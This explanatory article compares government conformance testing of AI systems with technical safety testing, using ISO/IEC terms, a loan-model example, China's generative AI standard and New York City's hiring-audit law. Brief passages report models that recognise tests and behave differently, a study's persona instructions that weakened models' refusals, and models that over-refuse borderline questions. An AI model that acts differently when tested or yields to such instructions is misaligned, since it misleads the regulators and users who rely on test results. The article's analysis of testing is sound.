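# Government conformance testing of AI systems and its relation to technical safety testing

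## What a conformance test establishes and what a safety test establishes

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, a process or an organisation meets stated requirements. Governments have long relied on it for ordinary goods. *ABC’s of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how independent laboratories in the United States test children's products, private certifiers approve radio transmitters, and federal inspectors check meat labels. Public bodies in China, the United States, Britain and the European Union now require something similar of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots, hiring tools, face recognition cameras, medical software and self-driving cars.

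The procedure often includes a conformance test, which checks whether a system meets a criterion fixed in advance. Engineers and researchers also run safety tests, which are technical investigations of how a system can fail or cause harm, whether or not any criterion exists. Passing a conformance test usually falls far short of proving that a system is safe, but people easily mistake it for proof because the two kinds of test use many of the same tools.

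### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

The standard terms come from ISO/IEC 17000, a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" (ISO/IEC, 2020). It does not define "conformity" on its own, and it leaves out legal compliance. A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, which can be an exact measurement or a phrase as loose as "safe to use". The object of assessment is whatever the requirement applies to, which may be a product, data set, design, person or organisation.

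ISO/IEC first compiled this vocabulary to certify manufactured goods, and for years kept it in a general guide. In 2000 their committee on conformity assessment decided to give the terms their own standard, which appeared in 2004. ISO/IEC added "verification" and "validation", among other terms, in the second edition in 2020, and confirmed it as current in September 2025.

An assessor can gather evidence through testing, inspection or audit. Testing determines one or more characteristics of the object being assessed by a set procedure. Inspection examines a design, a product or an installation, and leaves more room for professional judgement. An audit collects records and statements of fact and compares them with the requirements. The evidence provides assurance only after somebody reviews it, decides that it shows the object meets the requirements, and issues a statement to that effect.

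The provider of an object, called the first party, issues a declaration of conformity. A third party, which is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user, issues a certification. An accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. Surveillance means repeating some of the assessment at intervals so that a statement of conformity stays valid.

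Second parties have a user's interest in the object being assessed, and ISO/IEC's examples include regulators that protect consumers. A government that tests a product itself is therefore not a third party in ISO/IEC's terms, however independent it is of the manufacturer. A consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as a first party, so hiring one does not turn self-assessment into third-party assessment. Carnahan and Phelps note that regulators generally accept a supplier's own declaration when a faulty product would do little damage, or when they can punish the supplier or pull the product from the market.

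A test result also covers less than a certificate does. In a draft guide to running assessment schemes, ISO/IEC (2025) explain that a laboratory's finding applies only to the items it tested, while the statement of conformity can cover the entire object. Someone has to justify extending the finding to the entire object, and with AI systems this is often the weakest part of the argument.

### A loan model that passes and a loan model that fails

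Suppose a bank uses a model that reads personal loan applications and recommends approval or refusal. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the firm that built the model is the provider. A regulator worries that such models turn away people who would have repaid, so it sets a pass mark of 10%. Among past borrowers who repaid, the model may refuse at most 10% of the women and at most 10% of the men. A laboratory runs the model on the files of 10,000 past borrowers and finds that it would have refused 7% of the women and 8% of the men who repaid, so the model conforms.

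A lending model that passes its conformance test may still be dangerous. The test's rule counts good borrowers turned away but not bad loans granted, so a model that approved every applicant would pass with a 0% rate of wrongful refusals while burdening thousands of people with debts they could not pay. A safety tester who tried odd inputs might also discover that the model recommends the largest possible loan whenever an applicant leaves the box for existing debts empty. The laboratory had no reason to look for that hazard because no criterion covers it.

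A rival model that refuses 11% of the women who repaid their loans fails the conformance test. But suppose its bank uses it only to sort incoming applications, and a trained clerk rereads every refusal and checks every approval against the applicant's other debts. Few people would come to harm. The model would still fail because the rule applies only to the model and doesn't count the clerk's checks, which prevent most of the harm.

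The laboratory knew when it was finished because the method fixed the files, the calculation and the pass mark. The safety tester has no fixed end point, so she stops when the money runs out or when new attempts no longer find new faults. Even if she has seen no failures by then, the system may still fail in use. Suppose she tests 3,000 applications drawn at random from those the bank receives and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1 in 1,000. At a bank with 200,000 applications a year, that still allows up to about 200 failures a year. Safety testers often choose cases they expect to cause failures instead of sampling at random, which finds faults faster but gives no direct estimate of how often those faults occur in use.

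A conformance laboratory reports a yes or a no, which a regulator can act on at once. A safety tester reports a list of faults and the conditions that trigger them, and someone then has to judge how much each fault matters. The terms in the ISO/IEC draft cover both kinds of result. Under the draft, the rules for a test may include a decision rule for turning a measurement into a verdict, or may have the laboratory report its results without a verdict.

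Conformance tests and safety tests also mislead in different ways. A conformance test misleads when its criterion doesn't cover the harm, or when the provider has tuned the system to meet the criterion and little else. A safety test misleads when the tester looks in the wrong places and readers take the lack of findings as evidence that the system is safe.

### The chain from legal aim to verdict

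A verdict of "compliant" is the end of a chain of decisions, most of which somebody made before the laboratory switched anything on.

| Link | In the loan example | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Legal aim | Lenders should not turn people away unfairly | The aim leaves out a harm, such as unpayable debt |
| Written requirement | The model must not wrongly refuse women or men too often | The text covers sex and omits age or origin |
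| Measurable property | The share of repaying borrowers whom the model would refuse | The figure ignores loans wrongly granted |
| Test method | Run the model on past files and count refusals | Tidy files hide what blank or odd entries do |
| Sample | 10,000 past borrowers | People whom the bank refused in the past are missing |
| Verdict | Both shares are at or below 10% | Chance decides the result near the pass mark |
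| Continued validity in use | The model and its applicants stay much as they were | The provider updates the model, or different people apply |

Carnahan and Phelps give an everyday example of a standard that measures properties that don't match its aim. If the aim is an electrically safe coffee pot, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not achieve it, even if every laboratory applies the standard perfectly.

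The sample in the loan example also leaves out people whom earlier clerks refused, because a bank learns who repays only by lending. Those may be the people the regulator had in mind. The sample could also be too small. If the files held only 400 women who repaid and the model refused 8% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points, so the true figure could lie between 5.3% and 10.7%, on either side of the 10% pass mark. With 4,000 women, the margin falls to about 0.8 points. The decision rule must specify in advance whether a measured 8% is enough or whether the whole range must lie below 10%. The ISO/IEC draft recommends stating requirements as outcomes, with limiting values and tolerances, partly so that different assessors reach the same answer.

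Very detailed rules make assessments comparable, but the draft warns that they can also narrow a scheme's reach and delay improvements to it. General rules are more flexible, but they leave so much to the assessor that two certificates from the same scheme can rest on different evidence.

Conformance testing draws on safety research mainly to choose which property to test, by what method and on what sample. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, tried to attach a concrete check to each broad requirement of the EU's law on AI. They divided the requirement for robustness (roughly, that a system keeps performing when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack) into resilience, resistance to attack, safe fallback and accuracy. Where laws, guidance and standards did not specify a technical procedure, they turned to the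 scientific literature. Their checks use safety tests as evidence of whether a system conforms, including stress testing with extreme loads and unusual cases, deliberately injected faults, and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

The value of red-teaming evidence depends on the quality of the attack. Buscemi and colleagues' red-teaming check examines whether adversarial testing "is conducted to uncover vulnerabilities". A provider that spent one afternoon on a weak attack could satisfy that wording as well as one that spent a month on a strong attack. They present their mapping as a reference to build on, and a strict assessor could ask for far more, but would need research showing what a competent attack looks like for this kind of system.

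NIST's *Outline* (2025) of a proposed standard for evaluating AI warns that evaluators cannot turn every objective into a testable criterion. When an aim has no good measure, a regulator can still put a number in the rule and laboratories can still measure it, but a pass then has little to do with the original aim, and nobody can tell this from the certificate. The problem is more serious where the law relies on the text of a standard, as in the EU, where following a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the European Commission's request) can create a presumption of compliance. If a system can detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as test recognition, even a well-chosen sample may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

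### Assessing the organisation instead of the system

An assessor can also examine how an organisation builds and manages an AI system, without testing the system itself. The best-known standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks through which an organisation governs its AI. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the standard lists 38 controls, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The ISO/IEC (2025) rules for bodies that issue these certificates class the work as third-party conformity assessment.

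The certificate comes from an independent assessor, but it covers the organisation. It shows that the organisation has a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it does not attest that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair". *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI that controls physical machines, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) adds that certification does not automatically bring compliance with EU law. The provider of the loan model could hold the certificate even if its model gives the largest loan to anyone who leaves the debts box blank. An auditor would check that the provider has a procedure for finding and fixing such faults, which gives some reassurance but would not itself reveal this fault.

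Process assessment can be as rigorous as checks on the finished product. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, reports that under the EU's older medical device rules, independent assessors expected software makers to submit their whole quality system for assessment. Nobody can test software exhaustively, and the assessors thought that product checks gave too little assurance. Current law no longer insists on this, yet CEN and CENELEC know of no software maker that has chosen the routes built around product checks. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written at Germany's national accreditation body, raises a similar doubt about whether several of the procedures that EU law borrows from other products suit AI systems.

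A sound process makes a sound system more likely, but it doesn't measure the system. Tests do, but only on the cases someone chose to try. Buscemi and colleagues therefore treat process controls and tests as complementary, and a verdict based on only one of them deserves some suspicion.

### Built to specification, or fit for the job

NIST borrows another distinction from ISO 9000, a standard on quality management. Verification checks that a product meets the requirements its developers started from, while validation checks that it meets the needs of its intended use. Suppose a provider promised a loan model that answers within two seconds and stays under the 10% limit. A laboratory can verify that the model does both. But if the bank lends mostly to farm workers who earn a year's income in three months, the model may still be unsuitable, because a model trained on monthly salaries may classify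 the other nine months as unemployment.

A provider can often verify a system on its own premises, but validating it requires knowledge of the user and the setting. NIST points out that this knowledge is spread across the supply chain. The developer understands the model but may not know how resellers and customers will use it, while customers know their own needs but lack the developer's technical insight. A conformance test before sale therefore tends to verify the system rather than validate it. The deployer is left to judge whether the system is fit for its intended use, and may be poorly equipped to do so.

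Testing terms are less settled in AI than in older fields. NIST complains that AI practitioners use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with each other and with how other professions use the term. In August 2026, when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the agency was still asking for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

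### Why learned systems strain the older model

Product testing developed around products such as water pipes, another of Carnahan and Phelps's examples. A standard states the pressure a pipe must withstand and how to test it, and manufacturers may use any material that passes. Engineers can specify nearly everything a pipe has to do. A pipe behaves in the ground much as it does in the laboratory, and it does not receive updates. The main statistical concern is whether the sampled pipes represent the batch. Every copy of a given version of an AI model is identical, so the laboratory does not need to sample copies. It has to sample inputs instead, which is harder because the possible inputs are unlimited.

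Developers train a model on examples largely because they cannot write out the rule they want it to follow, so no complete specification exists to check the model against. NIST judged in 2025 that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models, and that evaluators will often have to accept probabilities instead. Engineers usually test a complex system by testing its parts and then the connections between them. This also works poorly for AI systems, because a model's behaviour is hard to predict and the components around it interact in complicated ways.

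A system's behaviour also depends on its setting. NIST warns that a system that performs well in one evaluation may not do so where people interact with it differently. For example, a bank clerk who notices that the loan model marks down applications with empty boxes may start typing zeros into them, giving the model inputs that no tester sampled.

A test result can stop being valid when the system or the world changes. Drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, can invalidate a result even if nobody touches the software. Providers also update their models often. The ISO/IEC draft advises those who run a scheme to state how far an object can change before it needs a new assessment. This is fairly easy for a pipe, where a new alloy means a new test, but the size of an edit to a learned model is a poor guide to its effect. If a provider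 retrains the loan model on one extra month of data, almost all of its internal numbers may shift by tiny amounts, and only running the test again will show whether the share of good borrowers refused has stayed at 8% or risen to 11%.

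## China's pass marks for generative AI services

China specifies numbers for most of the steps that turn a legal aim into a pass or fail verdict on chatbots, image generators and similar services. Under national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, testers ask a service's model questions on sensitive subjects, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 types of content, which range from incitement to subvert the state to breaches of privacy. Providers use the standard to prepare a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

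The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, so the legal duty comes from a separate regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services) took effect in August 2023. It covers anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, and exempts organisations that build or use such systems without offering them to the public. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must assess its security and file it with the authorities. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, found from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 that this generally includes every public-facing chatbot and image generator.

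*Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full English translation of the standard by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. State institutes and universities drafted the standard with Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and other firms, so some of the companies that must meet the pass marks helped write them.

### Who files and who tests

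The Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes the filing process. A company gets the form from the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration and assesses its own service. It then submits its assessment report, test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data. It also supplies test accounts, some with its extra content filters and some without, so that officials can examine both the model alone and the service that users would get. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own technical test. A company that fails corrects its documents or adjusts its model and applies again. After a pass, the national office reviews the documents again, carries out its own technical review and issues a filing number.

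The company therefore assesses itself first, and the regulator then runs its own tests. The method for the self-assessment is public, but the authorities do not publish the questions or marks for their tests. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise agreed that the official test focuses on content, and described repeated rounds in which a company retrained its model until the regulator was satisfied. Some said that the regulator had delegated the testing to outside agencies. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials question models about political topics and President Xi Jinping. One company told the Financial Times that its model failed the first round for reasons the company could not work out, and passed later after some guesswork.

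Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a registration or a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who said lawyers had observed that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argued that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The Guangzhou procedure fits Sheehan's description better, because a company gets a number only after passing an official test. No failure is final, however, because companies can adjust and resubmit. The regulator lists only the services that pass, so outsiders cannot work out what share fail at first. In Beijing the average filing took two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

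MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 services on the list at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A further 955 applications had registered with local offices. Registration is a simpler process for products that call a model someone else has already filed, and the Guangzhou guide does not require a safety assessment report for it.

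### The test in numbers

The standard sorts its 31 types of risk into five groups. Eight types are violations of "socialist core values", which include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including health, reputation and privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

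| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% or more free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% or more free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | 95% or more refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | 5% or fewer refused |
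| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each kind (text, images and so on) | 96% or more acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data of each kind | 98% or more acceptable |

Providers must refresh the question banks at least once a month. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before filtering, so a provider cannot reach it by blocking keywords in that output. A model that scores 90% exposes its users to forbidden content less than a tenth of the time, because filters remove some of it and most users ask about things other than the test topics.

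A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so a model that refused every question would score 100% on the first two checks. The limit on refusals prevents such a model from passing. The questions that a model must answer cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing to discuss China.

Most of these numbers come from TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) reproduces it in English. TC260-003 called for three 1,000-question checks, one by people, one by keyword and one by a classification model (software trained to sort text into categories). The 2025 standard merges the keyword and classifier checks into one.

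TC260-003 listed all the marks as requirements. The main text of the 2025 standard keeps only the 90% mark for answers and a rule against using any data source with more than 5% illegal or harmful material. The refusal limits, the 96% and 98% marks for training data and the sizes of the question banks have moved to an appendix "for reference". On paper, the appendix now describes one way to carry out the assessment, though officials may well keep treating its contents as requirements.

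### How often a service near the mark passes

A test of 1,000 questions estimates a model's true rate, *p*, which is the share of all possible questions of the same kind that it would answer acceptably. If each question is an independent trial, the number of acceptable answers follows a binomial distribution with mean 1,000*p* and standard deviation √(1,000*p*(1 − *p*)). A model with a true rate of 88% would average 880 acceptable answers, with a standard deviation of about 10. The 900 it needs to pass is almost two standard deviations above that average.

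| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one 1,000-question check |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The check very reliably separates a model at 88% from one at 92%. Between those values, the result depends heavily on chance. A model at exactly 90% passes one check about half the time. If testers draw separate questions for the human and automated checks, it passes both about 28% of the time. A careful provider would therefore aim for 92% or more.

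A careless provider could draw another sample after failing, because the standard doesn't limit the number of attempts. A model with a true rate of 89% has a 52% chance of passing at least one of four fresh draws (1 − 0.83⁴). The provider could then report only the successful draw, and its report of that draw would be accurate.

The refusal checks are less precise because they use only 300 questions. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse passes about 10% of the time, and one that refuses 97% passes about 98% of the time. For training data, a sample of 4,000 items gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points around a 96% result, whether the collection holds a million items or a billion. In a collection of a billion items, a 96% pass mark still allows as many as 40 million that fail.

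These figures also somewhat overstate the test's precision. Questions on the same risk are similar, and a model that mishandles one will often mishandle others, so real scores vary more from one draw of questions to the next than the binomial formula predicts. Models can also give a different answer to the same question on another try.

### What one average hides

The question bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 types under core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14 types. These minimums total 1,130 questions, so in a bank of 2,000 the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. Every question counts equally towards a single score.

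Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to all 50 questions on health-based discrimination and acceptable answers to the other 1,950. It scores 97.5% on the full bank. A draw of 1,000 questions can include at most 50 bad answers, so the chatbot always passes. It could fail every question on three more types of the same size and still score exactly 90% on the full bank. If the bank holds only the minimum of 20 questions for each of the seven types of harm to other people's rights, a chatbot that failed only those 140 questions would score 93%.

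The shared score also lets good results on political questions offset poor results elsewhere. A provider that expects officials to care most about political content might use all 870 spare questions for it, bringing the core values questions to 1,270 of the 2,000. A model that handled all of those correctly could mishandle 200 of the other 730, or 27%, and still pass.

The refusal check adds little protection. It covers only core values and discrimination, and a bank of 500 questions needs only 20 on each type of risk. A model that wrongly answered all 20 questions on one type but refused the other 480 would have a refusal rate of 96% and would usually pass.

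If each type had its own 90% mark, a model with a true rate of 90% on every type would almost certainly miss the mark on some of the 31 types by chance, because the margin of error with 50 questions is about 8 points. If the mark were lowered to 35 of 50 questions on each type, that model would almost never fail, and a model that got half of one type wrong would pass less than once in 200 attempts. Testers would have to use all 50 questions on each type, rather than the 25 or so they get from a random draw of 1,000.

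### Questions the provider writes and trains on

The standard sets the number of questions and their subjects but not their difficulty, so the provider, which writes the question bank, decides how hard the test is. A question on health-based discrimination could be as simple as "Is it right to refuse a job to someone with diabetes?" or could be a long role-play designed to get a model to write a discriminatory job advert.

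The standard also recommends a way of making models safer that can distort the test results. A provider may build a bank of questions known to draw out risky answers, use it to optimise the model, and then test the model again. The standard describes this bank separately from the one for the 90% check, but it does not forbid using the same questions in both. It says providers should store safety-labelled data in isolation and must keep the computers that train a model apart from those that serve users, but neither rule keeps test questions out of training.

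A model can learn good answers to particular questions without learning to handle new ones. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 80% of questions it has never seen, and training on its provider's question bank raises its score on that bank to 98%. If the provider then replaces 200 of the bank's 2,000 questions in a monthly update, the model scores about 96% on the updated bank (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80). It passes a 90% mark that it would miss by ten points on entirely new questions. The standard requires the update but doesn't specify how many questions must change. Providers train models on risky questions to improve their answers to similar new ones, and this usually works, but measuring the improvement requires questions held back from training.

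The regulator's unpublished test can serve as that held-back set, which is a good reason to keep it secret. Companies have tried to anticipate it. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, a post on a linguistics blog, quotes a Wall Street Journal report from July 2024 that the regulator required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. Those figures are at least ten times the minimums in the written standard. Agencies that work like exam tutors have since appeared to help companies train their chatbots for the test, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a summary of another Wall Street Journal report. The more closely their practice questions resemble the official ones, the less the official result indicates how a chatbot would answer questions it hasn't practised.

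### An outside test of 20 models

Outsiders can build their own tests from the published criteria. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tongji University in Shanghai that appeared in September, tested 20 large language models (LLMs), 11 of them from outside China, on 2,303 questions in Chinese. Of the questions, 2,100 came from a public test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both of which also helped draft the 2025 standard. Legal scholars wrote the other 203, on China's constitution. The team applied the 2024 document, whose 31 risk types match those in the current standard.

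A majority vote of three other language models determined whether each answer complied and whether it was a refusal. Legal experts corrected a sample of the cases on which these models disagreed, and the team turned the corrections into guidance for the models.

A model's country of origin was a poor guide to its score. Anthropic's Claude-4.5 complied on 98.3% of questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 95.7%, compared with 98.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 96.8% for Moonshot's Kimi-K2. The Chinese model Yi-34B, which predates the 2024 document, complied on only 73.2%. Five of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold, although their developers presumably did not design them to. But Chinese models had a higher average in every category, with the widest gap on the constitution and core values and a narrow one on commercial violations.

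Cui and colleagues found that some models achieved high compliance by tending to refuse ambiguous or borderline questions, which made them less useful. Another group complied while still answering. A third refused often but still broke the rules, which the team attributes to rigid rules of thumb that led the models to refuse the wrong questions. The benchmark does not separately score questions that a model should answer, so its results can't be used to identify which frequent refusers would exceed the standard's 5% limit on refusing such questions.

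In a further experiment, the team added hostile instructions to the questions. When a prompt gave the model an aggressive anti-socialist persona and told it not to refuse, average compliance fell from 97.0% to 90.6% for the Chinese models in the experiment, and from 88.6% to 61.4% for the other models. The Chinese standard requires providers to monitor for malicious inputs, but its 90% check need not include questions with such instructions.

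The study also indicates how much the result depends on the judge. Three legal experts independently labelled 249 answers, and their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A single model judge without expert guidance matched the experts' majority view on 94.4% of answers but caught only 59% of the violations, or 13 of an implied 22. The full panel with guidance caught 21.

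Errors of that size can matter more than sampling error. A service with a true rate of 87% would have less than a 1% chance of passing with an accurate judge. The single judge would miss so many of its violations that, even after some false alarms, the measured rate would be about 90.4%, and the service would pass roughly two times in three. Twenty-two violations are too few to estimate the judge's error rate precisely, but enough to show why the standard also has people read 1,000 answers.

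### After the filing number

The standard requires providers to have arrangements for a new in-house assessment when they make an "important" update to a model. It doesn't define "important" and has no clause on sending the new results to the regulator. The Interim Measures do require providers to amend their filings when details change. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded one such amendment, on a list of more than 1,200 services. Providers almost certainly updated more than one model in those two months, so most updates seem not to appear in the public record.

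While a service is in use, the provider must also test its model regularly and fix any problems it finds, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and handle complaints within a set time. Bit Wise found signs that the regulator stays in touch with providers after launch, as it does with older online platforms. CSET questions how far anyone can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new versions.

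Officials do act against services already on the market. In the first phase of a campaign they reported on in July 2026, they dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. There were several times as many of these products as there are services and applications on the public lists, so most of the products had probably never gone through a filing, and the quality of the test would have made no difference to those.

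### The argument over published pass marks

Published pass marks let a company test its own model before it approaches the regulator and see how much it must improve. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a commentary on the 2024 document, accepts that the rules may hold back China's AI industry but says they make the security requirements clearer. The explicit limit on refusals also discourages companies from blocking every question that mentions politics, which would otherwise be a nervous provider's best option. Because the marks are public, anyone can calculate their weaknesses, which is impossible when a regulator requires only that a system be "safe".

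Neither the 2024 document nor the 2025 standard explains why the pass mark is 90%, and the same 10% allowance applies to incitement to terrorism and to breaches of business ethics. The list of risks is also contentious. CSET notes that some of them, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, are recognised around the world, while the guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history are specific to a heavily censored internet. A user in another country would learn little from a pass about whether the model treats people fairly, because the score combines results on discrimination with results on politics.

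The pass marks also do not cover some of the hazards that safety researchers worry about most. TC260-003 required providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for any of these. The 2025 standard drops the passage.

Companies can't reliably predict the outcome of a filing from the published marks, because the official test comes afterwards and has no public criterion. A company can meet every number in the standard and still have to change its model. If the regulator published the official pass marks and the share of questions on each subject, and kept only the questions secret, companies would know what they had to achieve without being able to rehearse the answers.

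## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish figures comparing their tools' results for applicants of different sexes and races, but the law sets no pass mark. China, by contrast, sets pass marks for AI services but keeps the official results secret.

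### Which employers need an audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ for employers, describes a covered tool as one that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques and "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The law applies to screening as well as the final choice. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time. The law does not cover software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position.

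Most disputes about coverage are about the phrase "substantially assists". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The weights an employer chooses can therefore determine whether it needs an audit, and nobody outside the company can see them. An employer needs an audit if it gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in a decision and gives an interview and a writing test 30% each. If it changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for the writing test, it no longer needs one, although the score still affects nearly as many applicants.

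The employer must arrange the audit, post a summary on its website, and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The tool's vendor has no duty under the law, though it may commission an audit for its customers to use. Auditors must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor. That makes them third parties in ISO/IEC's sense, but DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, so an employer has no official assurance that its auditor is competent.

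Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance* that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. They put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for a single continuous violation.

### How auditors calculate the figures

For a tool that selects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate, the share of the group's applicants whom the tool advances. For a tool that scores people, the auditor reports each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Auditors calculate these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, such as Asian women.

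| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 21 | 21% | 0.70 |

With groups this small, the ratio is a rough estimate. The standard error of its logarithm is √(0.70/60 + 0.79/21) ≈ 0.22, which gives a 95% range from about 0.45 to 1.08. In the long run, the tool might select women at less than half the rate of men, or at a slightly higher rate than men. If it had selected three more women, the ratio would have been 0.80. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the range would narrow to between 0.61 and 0.80.

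Chance can also make a fair tool look unfair. If a tool selected 30% of both men and women in the long run, samples of 200 and 100 would still produce a ratio below 0.8 almost a quarter of the time. Audits that compare more than a dozen combinations of race and sex will show low ratios by chance more often, because they compare each group with whichever one happened to do best.

DCWP lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and it doesn't require statistical significance. A percentage cutoff handles small samples poorly. An auditor must report a ratio for a group of 20 among 1,000 applicants, even though it is nearly meaningless, but may omit a group of 1,900 among 100,000, whose ratio would be quite precise.

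Another weakness of the scoring rate is that employers rarely set their cutoff at the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, 80 men and 20 women, the interview rates are 16% and 4%, a ratio of 0.25 that the audit would not show.

### A published number without a pass mark

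An employer complies by commissioning the audit and publishing the result, whatever it is. According to DCWP's guidance, the law requires no specific action when an audit seems to show a disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group more than another. Anti-discrimination laws still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

People often compare the figures with the "four-fifths rule" in federal employment guidelines, a rule of thumb under which agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule does not determine whether an employer has discriminated, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it. A federal investigator or a plaintiff's lawyer would ask about the woman-to-man ratio of 0.70 in the table, but the employer could publish it and keep using the tool.

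People often miss this distinction. Some news outlets told readers that companies must prove their software is free of bias. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

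### What an audit can miss

The audit does not test whether a tool accurately selects people who can do the job. Even a tool that picked applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 in any large sample. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. Checking this is what the first section called validation, and Local Law 144 does not require employers to do it.

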